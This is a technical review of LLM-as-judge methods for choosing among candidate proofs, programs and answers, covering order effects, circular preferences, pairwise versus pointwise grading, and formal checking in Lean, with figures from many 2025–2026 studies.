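Circular triples can be rare and still affect many selections, since eight candidates form 56 triples. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four AI judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents for coherence. Between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were circular, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one circular triple. Many of these triples would not involve the best candidates. When Guan and Du redrew their knockouts five times, accuracy on each set of problems varied by at most 4.3 percentage points.

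Most circles seem to come from comparisons between answers of similar quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small models compare school texts in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. No full circles remained. The usual inconsistency was that A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C, which is reasonable if the judge can't detect small differences. However, a lack of circles doesn't show that the judge is right, because a judge that always prefers the longer solution never produces one.

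### Order effects

AI judges can also favour a solution because of where it appears in the prompt. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the two answers and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they repeated the question unchanged. Swapping changed 37 and 21 more verdicts in 100 for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 more for five language models from 2026. It still changed up to 24 more for models like Jev, which return probabilities.

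The problem persists on harder tasks. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts after a swap on general chat questions, and 17% on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. They had turned off the models' reasoning where they could, which may have made the results worse. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset, compared with the roughly 50% expected from tossing a coin.

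Most of the changes occur in close pairs. In Denney and DiGiuseppe's study, Jev changed about 9% of 27,367 verdicts after a swap. It changed 37% of the verdicts where its confidence was lowest and none of the 12,103 it gave with a probability above 0.95.

Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order does not remove the effect of that order. Norman and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen 3 8B, had a test-retest reliability of 0.99 but favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons. The error therefore recurs across votes unless the order changes between them.

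One remedy is to add an order term γ to the Bradley-Terry model, an approach that *DIAL* (2026) traces back to the 1970s:

P(A beats B when A comes first) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b + γ))).

Suppose a judge would pick the correct solution 80% of the time if order had no effect, and γ is 1. The judge then picks it 92% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, for an average of 76%.

Another remedy is to ask in both orders, as Guan and Du do, and choose at random when the two verdicts disagree. For a single judge, this is no more accurate than asking once in a random order, which again gives 76%. But agreement between the two orders identifies the more reliable verdicts. If the errors in the two orders are independent, the verdicts in this example agree 58% of the time, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. A developer could then collect more votes on the pairs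 where the verdicts disagree.

Averaging the judge's probabilities in the two orders keeps more information than tossing a coin. For the models that return probabilities, Lukassen and colleagues found that averaging doubled the cost and changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points. Xu and colleagues found that averaging reduced GPT-4-Turbo's circular preferences by 17% to 44% compared with using a random order, but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Letting the judge declare ties worsened both order effects and circular preferences.

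## Does comparison select better mathematical proofs than grading does?

Experts can check a proof written in ordinary language, but checking is slow and they sometimes disagree. In 2025, three research teams had AI judges choose among several proofs of the same problem, either by comparing them or by grading them one at a time. One team found that comparing worked better, another found that grading did, and the third repeated both tests and found no consistent winner.

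### Eight proofs per problem

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, collected 5,062 proofs of 1,010 contest problems, written by six AI models. Thirteen people marked the proofs correct or incorrect. All of them had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stages of selection for it. Two people marked about a tenth of the proofs independently, and they agreed on 90.4% of them. This is the figure that Mahdavi and colleagues give as the markers' accuracy, but agreement understates accuracy, because two markers disagree whenever either one makes a mistake alone. If each marker is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, then

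(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which makes p about 5%.

For the selection experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs of each problem and then judged its own work in four ways:

- It marked each proof correct or incorrect, and the system chose any proof that passed.
- It scored each proof from 0 to 7, and the system chose one with the highest score.
- It compared proofs in a knockout.
- It compared every proof with every other, with ties allowed, and the system chose the proof with the highest Bradley-Terry score. The team calls this method Swiss, but it is a full round robin.

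Without selection, 26% of proofs were correct. Selecting by grading raised this to 36%, and the best comparison method raised it to 47%. On the 60 problems for which people had marked all eight proofs, both comparison methods did about 10 percentage points better than both grading methods, and the round robin was 3 points ahead of the knockout. Grading stopped improving after about five proofs, while comparison was still improving at eight.

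A ten-point lead on 60 problems is only six problems. Dekoninck and colleagues argue that the differences are significant because every method chose from the same proofs, but significance also depends on how often each method succeeded where the other failed. If comparing succeeded on six problems where grading failed, and grading never did the reverse, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If the split was 11 to 5, it would occur 21% of the time. The round robin also did better on a larger set of 134 problems, which supports the result, although the two sets overlap.

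### Sixteen proofs and a marking scheme

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. OpenAI's o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025 contests, and experts scored all 464 proofs out of 7. The team's grader, ProofGrader, is also based on o3. It scores each proof five times, using a reference solution and a marking scheme for that problem, and takes the median.

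The marking schemes assign points to specific steps. For one problem about polynomials, the scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and 2 for proving that this is impossible if all the roots are real and distinct.

The proofs that ProofGrader chose had an average expert score of 4.14, compared with 2.48 for proofs chosen by o3's correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 4.62 for the best possible choices. ProofGrader also beat pairwise round-robin and knockout tournaments at every number of candidates tested. Both tournaments did better than picking at random.

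Much of ProofGrader's accuracy came from the reference solution and marking scheme it was given. On a separate set of 435 proofs, o3's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 1.68 points when it had only the problem and the proof. The average error fell to 1.33 with a reference solution, 1.07 with a marking scheme and 0.96 with both. Without either, o3 overscored bad proofs in particular. It gave one proof 7 out of 7 and described it as essentially correct. With both, it gave the same proof 1 out of 7 because it found that a key inequality could fail.

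Ma and colleagues do not state whether the judge had the marking scheme when it compared proofs. If it didn't, the experiment may mainly show the value of a marking scheme. The exam studies found that comparison loses most of its advantage when examiners have a good marking scheme.

The grader also had the advantage of using the same marking schemes as the experts. When the team gave o3 a new scheme, written by the same model from the same instructions, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16. In practice, someone who needs a proof for a new problem has no reference solution, since that would already be a proof.

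### The same proofs with two other judges

Mahdavi and colleagues repeated both experiments with two other judges, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They averaged 32 gradings of each proof and compared the results with those of a round robin. Because results varied widely between runs, they repeated everything with eight random seeds. The better method depended on the judge and the set of proofs. Adding a reference proof and marking scheme helped neither method and made Qwen3-235B worse.

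The three teams divided the judge's effort very differently. The table shows how many times the judge read a proof, where each comparison counts as two readings. It assumes that Dekoninck and colleagues graded each proof once.

| Experiment | Proofs per problem | Readings for grading | Readings for a round robin | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 8 | 8 | 56 | Comparing |
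| Ma and colleagues | 16 | 80 | 240 | Grading |
| Mahdavi and colleagues, o4-mini's proofs | 8 | 256 | 56 | No consistent winner |
| Mahdavi and colleagues, o3's proofs | 16 | 512 | 240 | No consistent winner |

In the first experiment, the round robin used seven times as many readings as grading. The extra readings can't fully explain why comparison did better, because the knockout needed only 14 readings and still clearly beat grading. Ties probably also hurt grading, because the system has to pick at random among proofs with the same verdict or score. Even a scale from 0 to 7 produces many ties when the judge uses only a few of the numbers. Landesberg reports that 66.5% of single-answer scores for chatbot responses were tied, and that comparing the responses directly revealed differences that didn't show up in the scores.

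Grading each proof repeatedly breaks most ties, even when each grading gives only a yes or no. For example, a proof that passes 24 of 32 gradings ranks above one that passes 15. This may be why Mahdavi and colleagues found no consistent advantage for 7-point grading over correct-or-incorrect verdicts, while both earlier teams had found one. Selection improved up to about 32 gradings per proof and then levelled off, as would happen if the remaining errors recur every time.

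For o4-mini's proofs, grading therefore used more than four times as many readings as comparing without consistently beating it. Seven gradings per proof would have matched the round robin's 56 readings, but would presumably have done somewhat worse than 32 gradings did. So when a judge has no marking scheme and can make only a few readings, comparing is probably better. Ma and colleagues' result is the exception, since their grader did better than comparison with a third of the readings. The marking scheme is the likely reason, though it didn't help the other two judges, so its benefit may depend on the model.

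### What counts as a better choice

The teams also measured success differently. Dekoninck and colleagues counted how often the chosen proof was correct, while Ma and colleagues averaged the experts' marks. On the 15 problems for which o3 wrote no correct proof, choosing a proof worth 4 marks over one worth 1 raises the average mark but not the number of correct proofs.

Correct-or-incorrect verdicts do badly when methods are compared by average mark, because a judge that rejects all 16 proofs has no way to choose the best of them. Mahdavi and colleagues found that 7-point grading beat them on this measure, and concluded that 7-point grading is better at finding the best incorrect proof.

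Partial credit is useful for some purposes, such as training a model. Ma and colleagues describe a proof that experts scored 6 out of 7 because of a small arithmetic slip, but that a correct-or-incorrect judge rejected. A developer would want to reward that proof during training. Another team has used ProofGrader's grading method to train a small model, QED-Nano, to write olympiad proofs.

The small number of problems is another weakness. If success means choosing a correct proof, only 14 of the 29 problems can distinguish one method from another, and each problem is worth 3.4 percentage points. Repeating the experiment with eight seeds reduces the randomness in the judge's answers but doesn't add problems.

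In both original experiments, the model that judged the proofs had also written them. Dekoninck and colleagues found that o3 and o4-mini judged their own proofs less accurately than proofs by other models. They gave the right verdict on 76.9% and 81.3% of their own proofs, respectively. A model that misses a mistake while writing a proof may well miss it again while judging. It isn't clear whether this harms grading more than comparison.

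### How strict is the prompt?

A grader's results can depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. Mahdavi and colleagues tried three prompts on 204 proofs from 2025 contests. The first was a general request to review each step. The second, from the Open Proof Corpus, was an instruction to accept a proof that would earn at least 5 marks out of 7. The third was an instruction to accept a proof only if every step is rigorously justified. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B, using the majority of five verdicts.

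| Prompt | Share of accepted proofs that were correct | Share of correct proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| General review | 42% | 95% |
| Accept at 5 marks out of 7 | 46% | 99% |
| Accept only full rigour | 94% | 45% |

The strict prompt seems mainly to have raised the judge's cut-off for accepting a proof, so the judge accepted far fewer wrong proofs but also rejected more than half of the correct ones. A judge that only compares proofs has no such cut-off, although the prompt's wording could still affect which faults it treats as serious.

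Asking the judge to check one step at a time had a similar effect. On another set of proofs, accepting a proof only if every step passed raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 74% to 89%, but cut the share of correct proofs that were accepted from 79% to 36%. In a long proof, the judge has many chances to reject a correct step.

### A knockout followed by repeated grading

Neither comparison nor grading works well alone when there are hundreds of candidate proofs. With 256 proofs, comparing every pair takes 32,640 comparisons, and grading every proof 32 times takes 8,192 calls to the judge. A knockout tournament takes 255 comparisons, but one wrong verdict can eliminate a correct proof.

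Mahdavi and colleagues therefore combined comparison with grading. A knockout reduces the 256 proofs to a shortlist of 16, and the judge then grades each shortlisted proof 32 times. The system returns the proof with the highest average grade. The knockout takes 240 comparisons and the grading takes 512 calls, for a total of 752.

The earlier knockout formula illustrates how this could help. Suppose 5% of the proofs are correct and the judge prefers a correct proof to a wrong one 80% of the time. After four rounds, about 28% of the 16 remaining proofs are correct, which makes the grader's job much easier. But if only one of the 256 proofs is correct, it has a 41% chance of reaching the shortlist. The wrong proofs that survive are also harder to grade than typical wrong proofs, as with any check on a winner.

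Most of the team's tests used problems with numerical answers, because a program can check those immediately. The combined method did at least as well as the knockout alone and clearly better than choosing the most common answer. With GPT-OSS-120B, it got every question right in all eight runs on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest.

There is much less evidence on proofs. The team tried the method on one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), chosen because GPT-OSS-120B could only just solve it. The combined method returned a correct proof half the time, while a baseline without the extra computation never did. That is encouraging, but one problem is little evidence about others, and we can't tell from this baseline how much each stage contributed.

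Comparison can also improve the verdict on a single proof. When the team asked a judge to assess the same proof several times, at least one assessment often identified the mistake even when the others missed it. They then had the judge compare the assessments and pick the best one. For GPT-OSS-120B, this raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 46% to 54%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 99% to 91%. Comparing assessments didn't help the judge choose among proofs.

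### Accurate judges that accept wrong proofs

A judge can score well on a test set without following the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that marks a proof incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle", and otherwise marks it correct only if the proof contains three hyphens in a row. On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, the rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It works because AI models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, separate sections with a row of hyphens.

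The rule is less impressive than it looks, because Dekoninck and colleagues report that 36% of these proofs were correct, so rejecting all of them would be right about 64% of the time. A small neural network that saw only a numerical summary of each problem and proof was right 75% of the time, which is stronger evidence that the text contains shortcuts. These shortcuts would be less useful for selection. All eight candidates answer the same problem and come from the same model, so the word "triangle" and the model's usual formatting do little to distinguish them.

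To see whether a judge follows the mathematics, the team also used 19 hard problems with whole-number answers. For each problem, they collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, so recognising the type of problem wouldn't help. After they trained a smaller judge on the human verdicts in the Open Proof Corpus, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54% on the 204 contest proofs. On the problems with numerical answers, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the variation between runs. The team suspects that the judge had mostly learned to reject proofs with missing justifications.

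Stronger judges make serious mistakes too. The team asked GPT-5 to check 48 proofs by GPT-OSS-120B of the two hardest problems from the 2025 USAMO. All 48 proofs were wrong, and GPT-5 judged 85% of them correctly, but the seven it accepted all had critical errors. Taking a majority of five verdicts didn't fix this, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct solution.

Seven out of 48 is a false positive rate of about 15%. If 5% of the proofs for a hard problem are correct, only about 27% of the proofs the judge accepts will be correct, even if it accepts every correct one.

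Newer judges still accept flawed proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested three inexpensive models on 1,000 olympiad proofs that experts had already marked, giving the models a reference solution each time. When all three models had to approve a proof, about one in seven of the approved proofs had been failed by the experts. Under this rule, the models accepted about 7% of failed proofs and rejected 22% of good ones. With a majority vote, they accepted about 16% of failed proofs and rejected 9% of good ones.

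In a smaller test on 200 proofs, the best of these models agreed with the experts about pass or fail as often as the far more expensive Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but the expensive models were better at ranking the proofs by quality. The best judge for accepting proofs may therefore not be the best for choosing among them.

### What formal proof checkers change

In Lean, the formal proof checker most widely used for AI proofs, the author writes the theorem and the proof in a programming language, and a program verifies that each step follows from the rules of logic. This is an absolute judgement that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the proof, and it has almost no false positives as long as nobody has changed the theorem. *MerLean-Prover* (2026), which describes an AI system for writing Lean proofs, counts a problem as solved only if Lean accepts the complete proof, the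 theorem is unchanged, and the proof uses no axioms beyond three standard ones. The limit on axioms also rules out a placeholder that lets Lean accept an unfinished proof.

Formal proofs offer this certainty, but in 2025 models could write them for far fewer problems. Dekoninck and colleagues compared formal and ordinary proofs on 114 problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. The best formal model they tested solved less than 19% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary proofs for almost 83%.

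That gap closed within about a year. Those problems came from PutnamBench, which has 672 problems in Lean. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the best system had solved 668, at an average cost of $68 per problem. By September, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026), five systems were reported to have solved all 672. By late 2026, AI developers were also publishing Lean versions of their major new proofs.

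When a system writes its proofs directly in Lean, the checker identifies any correct attempt, so comparison is unnecessary. The success rate with N attempts is therefore pass@N.

Lean verifies whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether that statement means the same as the original problem. If a translator accidentally includes two contradictory assumptions, anything can be proved from them, and Lean will accept the proof. A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the ordinary proof behind it was sound, because the translator may have fixed a mistake.

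Formal proof is also harder outside contest mathematics. Lean's library lacks many of the definitions and results that advanced work relies on. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark for advanced mathematics, includes building this missing theory in its task. Grayzel expects people and AI judges to keep grading most proofs in ordinary language until formal methods cover the breadth of research mathematics.

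Comparison can help decide which ordinary proof to translate first. In the earlier example with eight solutions, a round robin put the only correct one first 65% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. If a persuasive wrong proof wins, the translator will probably get stuck at the false step. The mistake then wastes time and money, but nobody accepts a false result.

Getting stuck doesn't prove that the chosen proof is wrong, however, since the cause may be the missing theory. In *AutoformBench*, an AI agent that reports failure before using 10% of its budget is told to keep working, because missing results are to be expected. Anyone with several candidate proofs therefore has to decide how long to spend on the first before trying the second.

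## Does comparison select better code and final answers, and does more computation help?

Experimenters can check a program by running tests and a numerical answer by comparing it with a reference answer, while hiding the tests and reference answers from the judge. They can then count how often the judge picks a correct candidate without paying experts to mark the candidates. Tests are only a partial check of correctness, as the re-examination of SWE-bench Verified showed, so "correct" in these experiments means that a program passed its tests.

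Even the strongest models could score much higher if a judge reliably picked the best of several attempts. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) quotes leaderboard figures for Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands on a computer. The share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts (pass@5) is higher than the share solved in a single attempt (pass@1) by 13.0 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A judge that picked a successful attempt whenever there was one would gain those points with no improvement in the model.

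Real judges achieve only part of the improvement that perfect choices would bring. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task in an older version of the benchmark. Success rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, or by about three tasks out of 89, while perfect choices would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, the same judge chose among three patches, each by a different model. Success rose from an average of 76.1% to 78.2%, while perfect choices would have reached 84.4%. Always using the best model's patch would have given 76.8%, so some of the gain on SWE-bench Verified was possible without a judge.

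### Rating programs two at a time

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, developed a selection method called V1-Infer. A model writes N answers to a problem and then judges its own work, reading two answers at a time and rating each from 1 to 10. The answer with the higher rating wins, and a clear win counts for more than a narrow one. If the ratings are r_i and r_j, the comparison has the weight

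w = max(|r_i − r_j|/9, 0.1).

Each answer's final score is its weighted share of wins,

μ = Σ w·v / Σ w,

where v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Suppose a program beats one opponent by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 6 to 7. The weights are 0.67 and 0.11, so μ is 0.86, while a plain count of wins would give 0.5. Ratings that differ by one point already have a weight of 0.11, so the minimum of 0.1 applies only to ties.

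The method first compares every answer with at least two others. It then uses the remaining comparisons on answers that are close together in the current ranking, as in a Swiss tournament, giving priority to pairs it has not yet compared. Like adaptive comparative judgement, it focuses on closely ranked answers because their order is the most uncertain.

Singh and colleagues compared this with a pointwise method, in which the same model rated each answer once, also from 1 to 10, and the system returned the highest-rated one. On CodeContests, a set of 165 programming problems, comparing answers raised the accuracy of OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20B model from 66.1% to 73.3%, a gain of 12 problems, and that of the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 39.4% to 46.1%. On mathematics problems with numerical answers from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), the gains were 10.0 and 6.7 percentage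 points.

The team also tested SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues in real software. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each issue and judged them without seeing the rest of the code. Taking the first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues, choosing by pointwise rating resolved 28.3%, and choosing by pairwise comparison resolved 33.3%. For one issue, two patches added the same condition to a program, but one left the next line unindented, which is an error in Python. Gemini chose the broken patch when it rated patches individually and the working one when it compared them.

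### Full marks for wrong programs

Singh and colleagues attribute many of the pointwise failures to score saturation, where a judge gives so many answers the top score that the scores no longer separate them. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 16 programs for one problem in LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, and four were correct. Rated separately, 12 of the programs received 10 out of 10. Only three of those 12 were correct, so a random pick from the top scorers would be correct 25% of the time, the same as a random pick from all 16.

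The pointwise method returned the first of the 12, which tried every combination of inputs and was too slow for large cases. Comparison selected a correct program that used a faster algorithm. But comparison can go wrong when programs look alike. On another problem, the pointwise method gave all 16 programs 10 out of 10, though only the first was correct. It returned that program only because it broke ties in favour of the earliest, while V1-Infer ranked it last.

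Saturation also affects judges that see two answers at once. When Kwok and colleagues had a judge rate two attempts together by writing a score for each, 26.7% of comparisons were ties. They removed the ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. Suppose the model gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives another an 80% chance of a 5 and a 20% chance of a 4. A judge that writes the most likely score gives both a 5, but the weighted averages are 4.6 and 4.8.

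In one example, the judge rated two attempts to speed up a database query 100 times on a five-point scale. It tied them 88 times and preferred the correct one 12 times, so breaking the ties at random would have picked the correct one 56% of the time. Averages on the same scale ranked the correct attempt higher 69 times, and averages on a 20-point scale did so 77 times. The judge had no new information, so the improvement came from rounding its ratings less. Across the benchmark, one reading scored in this way was about as accurate as 16 ordinary readings.

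### Did pointwise scoring get enough readings?

In the first tests of V1-Infer, the pointwise judge used the same scale as V1-Infer's judge but read each program only once. With 16 programs and the largest budget, V1-Infer makes 48 comparisons, so its judge reads each program six times on average. Extra readings would have broken many of the pointwise judge's ties.

Singh and colleagues also ran a test in which both methods made 64 calls to the model. The pointwise method wrote 32 programs and rated each one, while V1-Infer wrote 16 programs and made 48 comparisons. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average accuracy on programming was about 33% for the pointwise method and 45% for V1-Infer. The budgets were still unequal, because the model reads two programs in each comparison call. The test also gave the pointwise method more programs when it needed more ratings of each one, and extra programs help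 little when the judge gives most of them full marks.

Buvanesh and colleagues compared the methods more fairly by counting all the text that the model read and wrote, and by letting the pointwise judge rate every answer several times and average the ratings. For each problem, the same model, either GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3.5-4B, wrote 128 answers and judged them. On LiveCodeBench, repeated pointwise rating, V1-Infer and their own method, which rates four answers together, all reached about the same peak accuracy. A large part of V1-Infer's original advantage on programs may therefore have come from its extra readings. On HMMT problems and logic puzzles, rating four answers together scored 2 to 7 points higher than the stronger of the other two methods.

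Two other teams compared the methods with unequal numbers of readings. The table includes them, with gains in percentage points.

| Experiment | Readings per answer, pointwise | Readings per answer, comparing | Gain from comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, CodeContests | 1 | up to 6 | 6.7 to 7.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, mathematics | 1 | up to 2 | 0.6 |
| Guan and Du, GPT-5.2's answers | 5 | 17.5 | 2.3 to 8.0 |
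| Buvanesh and colleagues, LiveCodeBench | equal cost | equal cost | about 0 |
| Buvanesh and colleagues, HMMT and puzzles | equal cost | equal cost | 2 to 7, in groups of four |

The experiment by Liu and colleagues was well matched in a different way, because they trained two versions of their judge on the same problems and solutions. One version gave verdicts on two solutions together, as PairJudge RM does, and the other judged one solution at a time. The version that saw pairs gave the right verdict on 67.3% of solutions, compared with 62.3% for the other. Each test pair contained two different final answers, so at most one could be correct, and only the judge that saw both could use that clue.

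The advantage almost disappeared when the two versions were used to select answers. With 64 candidate solutions for each of 500 problems, the version that saw pairs returned the right answer 79.2% of the time. The other version rejected the solutions it thought wrong, and the system returned the most common answer among the rest. This method reached 78.6%, a difference of three problems.

### Errors that repetition can't remove

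More readings make a judge more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Buvanesh and colleagues separated these effects by looking at every pair with one correct and one wrong answer. Let p be the chance that the whole scoring procedure fails to put the correct answer above the wrong one. Record each failure as 1 and each success as 0. The average of these numbers is p and the ideal value is 0, so the squared bias is p². Their variance is p(1 − p), and the two parts add up to the ranking error:

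p² + p(1 − p) = p.

Suppose a judge's ratings of the same answer vary with a standard deviation of 2, and its average ratings for two answers differ by 1 point. The effect of repeating the ratings depends on which answer the judge rates higher on average.

| | Chance of wrong order | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the correct answer, 1 reading each | 36% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Favours the correct answer, 16 readings each | 8% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
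| Favours the wrong answer, 1 reading each | 64% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Favours the wrong answer, 16 readings each | 92% | 0.85 | 0.07 |

Repeating the comparison reduces variance by the same amount for both kinds of pair, but it corrects the error in the first kind and makes the error almost certain in the second. Bias can therefore fall at first, as pairs of the first kind are corrected, and then level off because pairs of the second kind remain wrong.

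The experiments followed this pattern. Doubling the rounds of scoring from 10 to 20 reduced variance by 19% to 28% but changed squared bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, and the team estimated that this share would reach 91% to 99% with many more rounds.

That estimate follows largely from how bias is defined. With unlimited independent readings, every average rating settles at a fixed value, so the procedure orders each pair correctly every time or never, unless the two averages are equal. Almost all of the remaining error therefore counts as bias. The size of that error is more informative. After 20 rounds, Qwen3.5-4B had a ranking error of 0.17 on its own HMMT answers and 0.23 on its own programs. Across both models and all three sets of problems, the accuracy of the selected answers levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128.

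Ties complicate the comparison with pointwise scoring because the formula counts every tie as a failure. If a judge always gives both answers 10 out of 10, p is 1 and the pair has the maximum bias, although a random choice would be right half the time. Pointwise scoring had a higher bias than joint scoring in these experiments, but some of the difference may come from ties at the top of the scale rather than a preference for wrong answers. The results for selected answers do not have this problem.

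### Groups of four

The team's own method, SCORPIO, divides the answers into random groups of four and has the judge rate all four in one call. It repeats this with new groups, then selects the answer with the highest average rating. Rating 128 answers once takes 32 calls in groups of four, 64 in pairs and 128 one at a time. The judge writes out its reasoning only once per group, so the same budget covers more rounds.

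One HMMT problem shows how judging solutions in a group can also reduce bias. The task was to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations. The correct answer is 1/576, which 45 of the 128 solutions gave, but 67 gave 576, so choosing the most common answer would fail. One wrong solution assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1. The judge gave this solution 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 trials when rating it alone, but only 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 trials when rating it in random groups of four. In one of those groups, the judge saw that another solution gave 1/576, checked whether the numbers could be smaller than 1, and found the mistake.

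If a solution gives 576, a random pair containing it has a 48% chance of including a different answer, and a random group of four has an 86% chance. This may partly explain why groups worked well on mathematics. With code, the judge can't see the programs' outputs, so it is harder to tell when two programs disagree. Larger groups are not always better. On LiveCodeBench, groups of eight had a higher bias than smaller groups, perhaps because the judge had too much to keep track of.

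The two teams' results differ on whether it is better to pair similar answers or random ones. In a test by Singh and colleagues on 131 LiveCodeBench problems, V1-Infer's pairing of similar answers reached 76.3% and random pairing 72.5%, a difference of five problems. Buvanesh and colleagues averaged their results over 20 runs and found that random pairing had a similar or lower ranking error when the judge made many comparisons. Pairing similar answers sometimes reduced bias, but the judge was less consistent on these harder comparisons. The five-problem difference may be due to chance, or the best pairing method may depend on the number of candidates, which was 16 in one study and 128 in the other.

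### Different questions and different judges

If a judge repeats its mistakes, asking it a different question may help more than asking the same one again. Guan and Du ran knockout tournaments in which five AI verifiers compared each pair of solutions. Each verifier considered a different aspect, such as logical soundness, calculation errors or knowledge of the subject, and the solution that more verifiers preferred won the match.

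The researchers tested the two parts of this method separately. In one test, the same verifiers approved or rejected each solution on its own, and the system returned the solution with the most approvals. In the other, a judge answered the general question of which solution was better, five times per match. The table shows accuracy for eight solutions by GPT-5.2, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini as the judge.

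| Method | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Legal chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing on five aspects | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% |
| Yes or no on five aspects | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 62.0% |
| Comparing on one general question, five times | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% |

Only the first and third methods had the same budget. Both compare solutions, and varying the question made a large difference between them. The first method also beat the second, but it read each solution 3.5 times as often, and its lead on HMMT could be due to chance. The general comparison did worse than the yes-or-no verdicts in all four columns, and in nine cases out of ten across five tasks and two models that wrote solutions. In these experiments, a good set of questions helped more than comparing did.

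Kwok and colleagues found a smaller benefit from splitting the question into separate criteria. Their judge picked the successful attempt in 75.2% to 76.4% of pairs when it used a single criterion, and in 78.3% when it combined three: whether the attempt met the requirements, produced the right output and avoided errors.

Changing the judge can also help. Buvanesh and colleagues first had Qwen3.5-4B judge its own answers, then had GPT-OSS-20B judge them instead. On HMMT problems, the ranking error dropped from 0.17 to 0.07, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 67.6% to 75.0%. On LiveCodeBench, the error dropped from 0.23 to 0.13, and accuracy rose from 57.0% to 71.6%. GPT-OSS-20B is a more capable model, which probably explains much of the gain.

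A different judge may be useful even if it is no better overall. Google's Gemma-4-E4B had almost the same bias as Qwen3.5-4B on the programs, but the two models disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, and Gemma was right on slightly more than half of those. Combining their ratings might therefore cancel some errors that repeated ratings from either model alone would not.

### How reliable is a single comparison?

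JudgeBench, which Norman and colleagues used to measure order effects, pairs one objectively correct response with one incorrect response. Guan and Du cite it as evidence that even strong judges struggle with difficult pairs. That evidence dates from 2025, and newer experiments suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the task. Guan and Du's panels ranged in accuracy from 78% on Humanity's Last Exam answers by GPT-5.2 to 92% on legal chess moves by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kwok and colleagues report 78.3% for Terminal-Bench, at the lower end of this range. All these judges were inexpensive models, so the strongest current models may well do better.

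In a knockout with eight candidates, the only correct solution would win 79% of the time at the higher accuracy and 48% at the lower.

Sometimes the main obstacle is a lack of correct candidates rather than the judge's errors. When GPT-5.2 wrote 16 solutions to each HMMT problem, 57.0% of the problems had no correct solution, and the tournament missed an available correct solution on only 1.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, 72.0% of the questions had no correct candidate, and the tournament chose wrongly on another 12.7%, nearly half of the questions that had one. A better judge would barely improve results on the HMMT problems, while on the exam questions both the solutions and the judge need to improve.

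### More candidates

A judge may not find the extra correct answers that come with more candidates. When Buvanesh and colleagues increased the number of programs per problem from 8 to 128, V1-Infer's accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose modestly, and the gap between it and pass@N grew from about 5 to 11 points. SCORPIO levelled off about 9 points below pass@8 with eight attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro at each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task, so the problem is not limited to small models.

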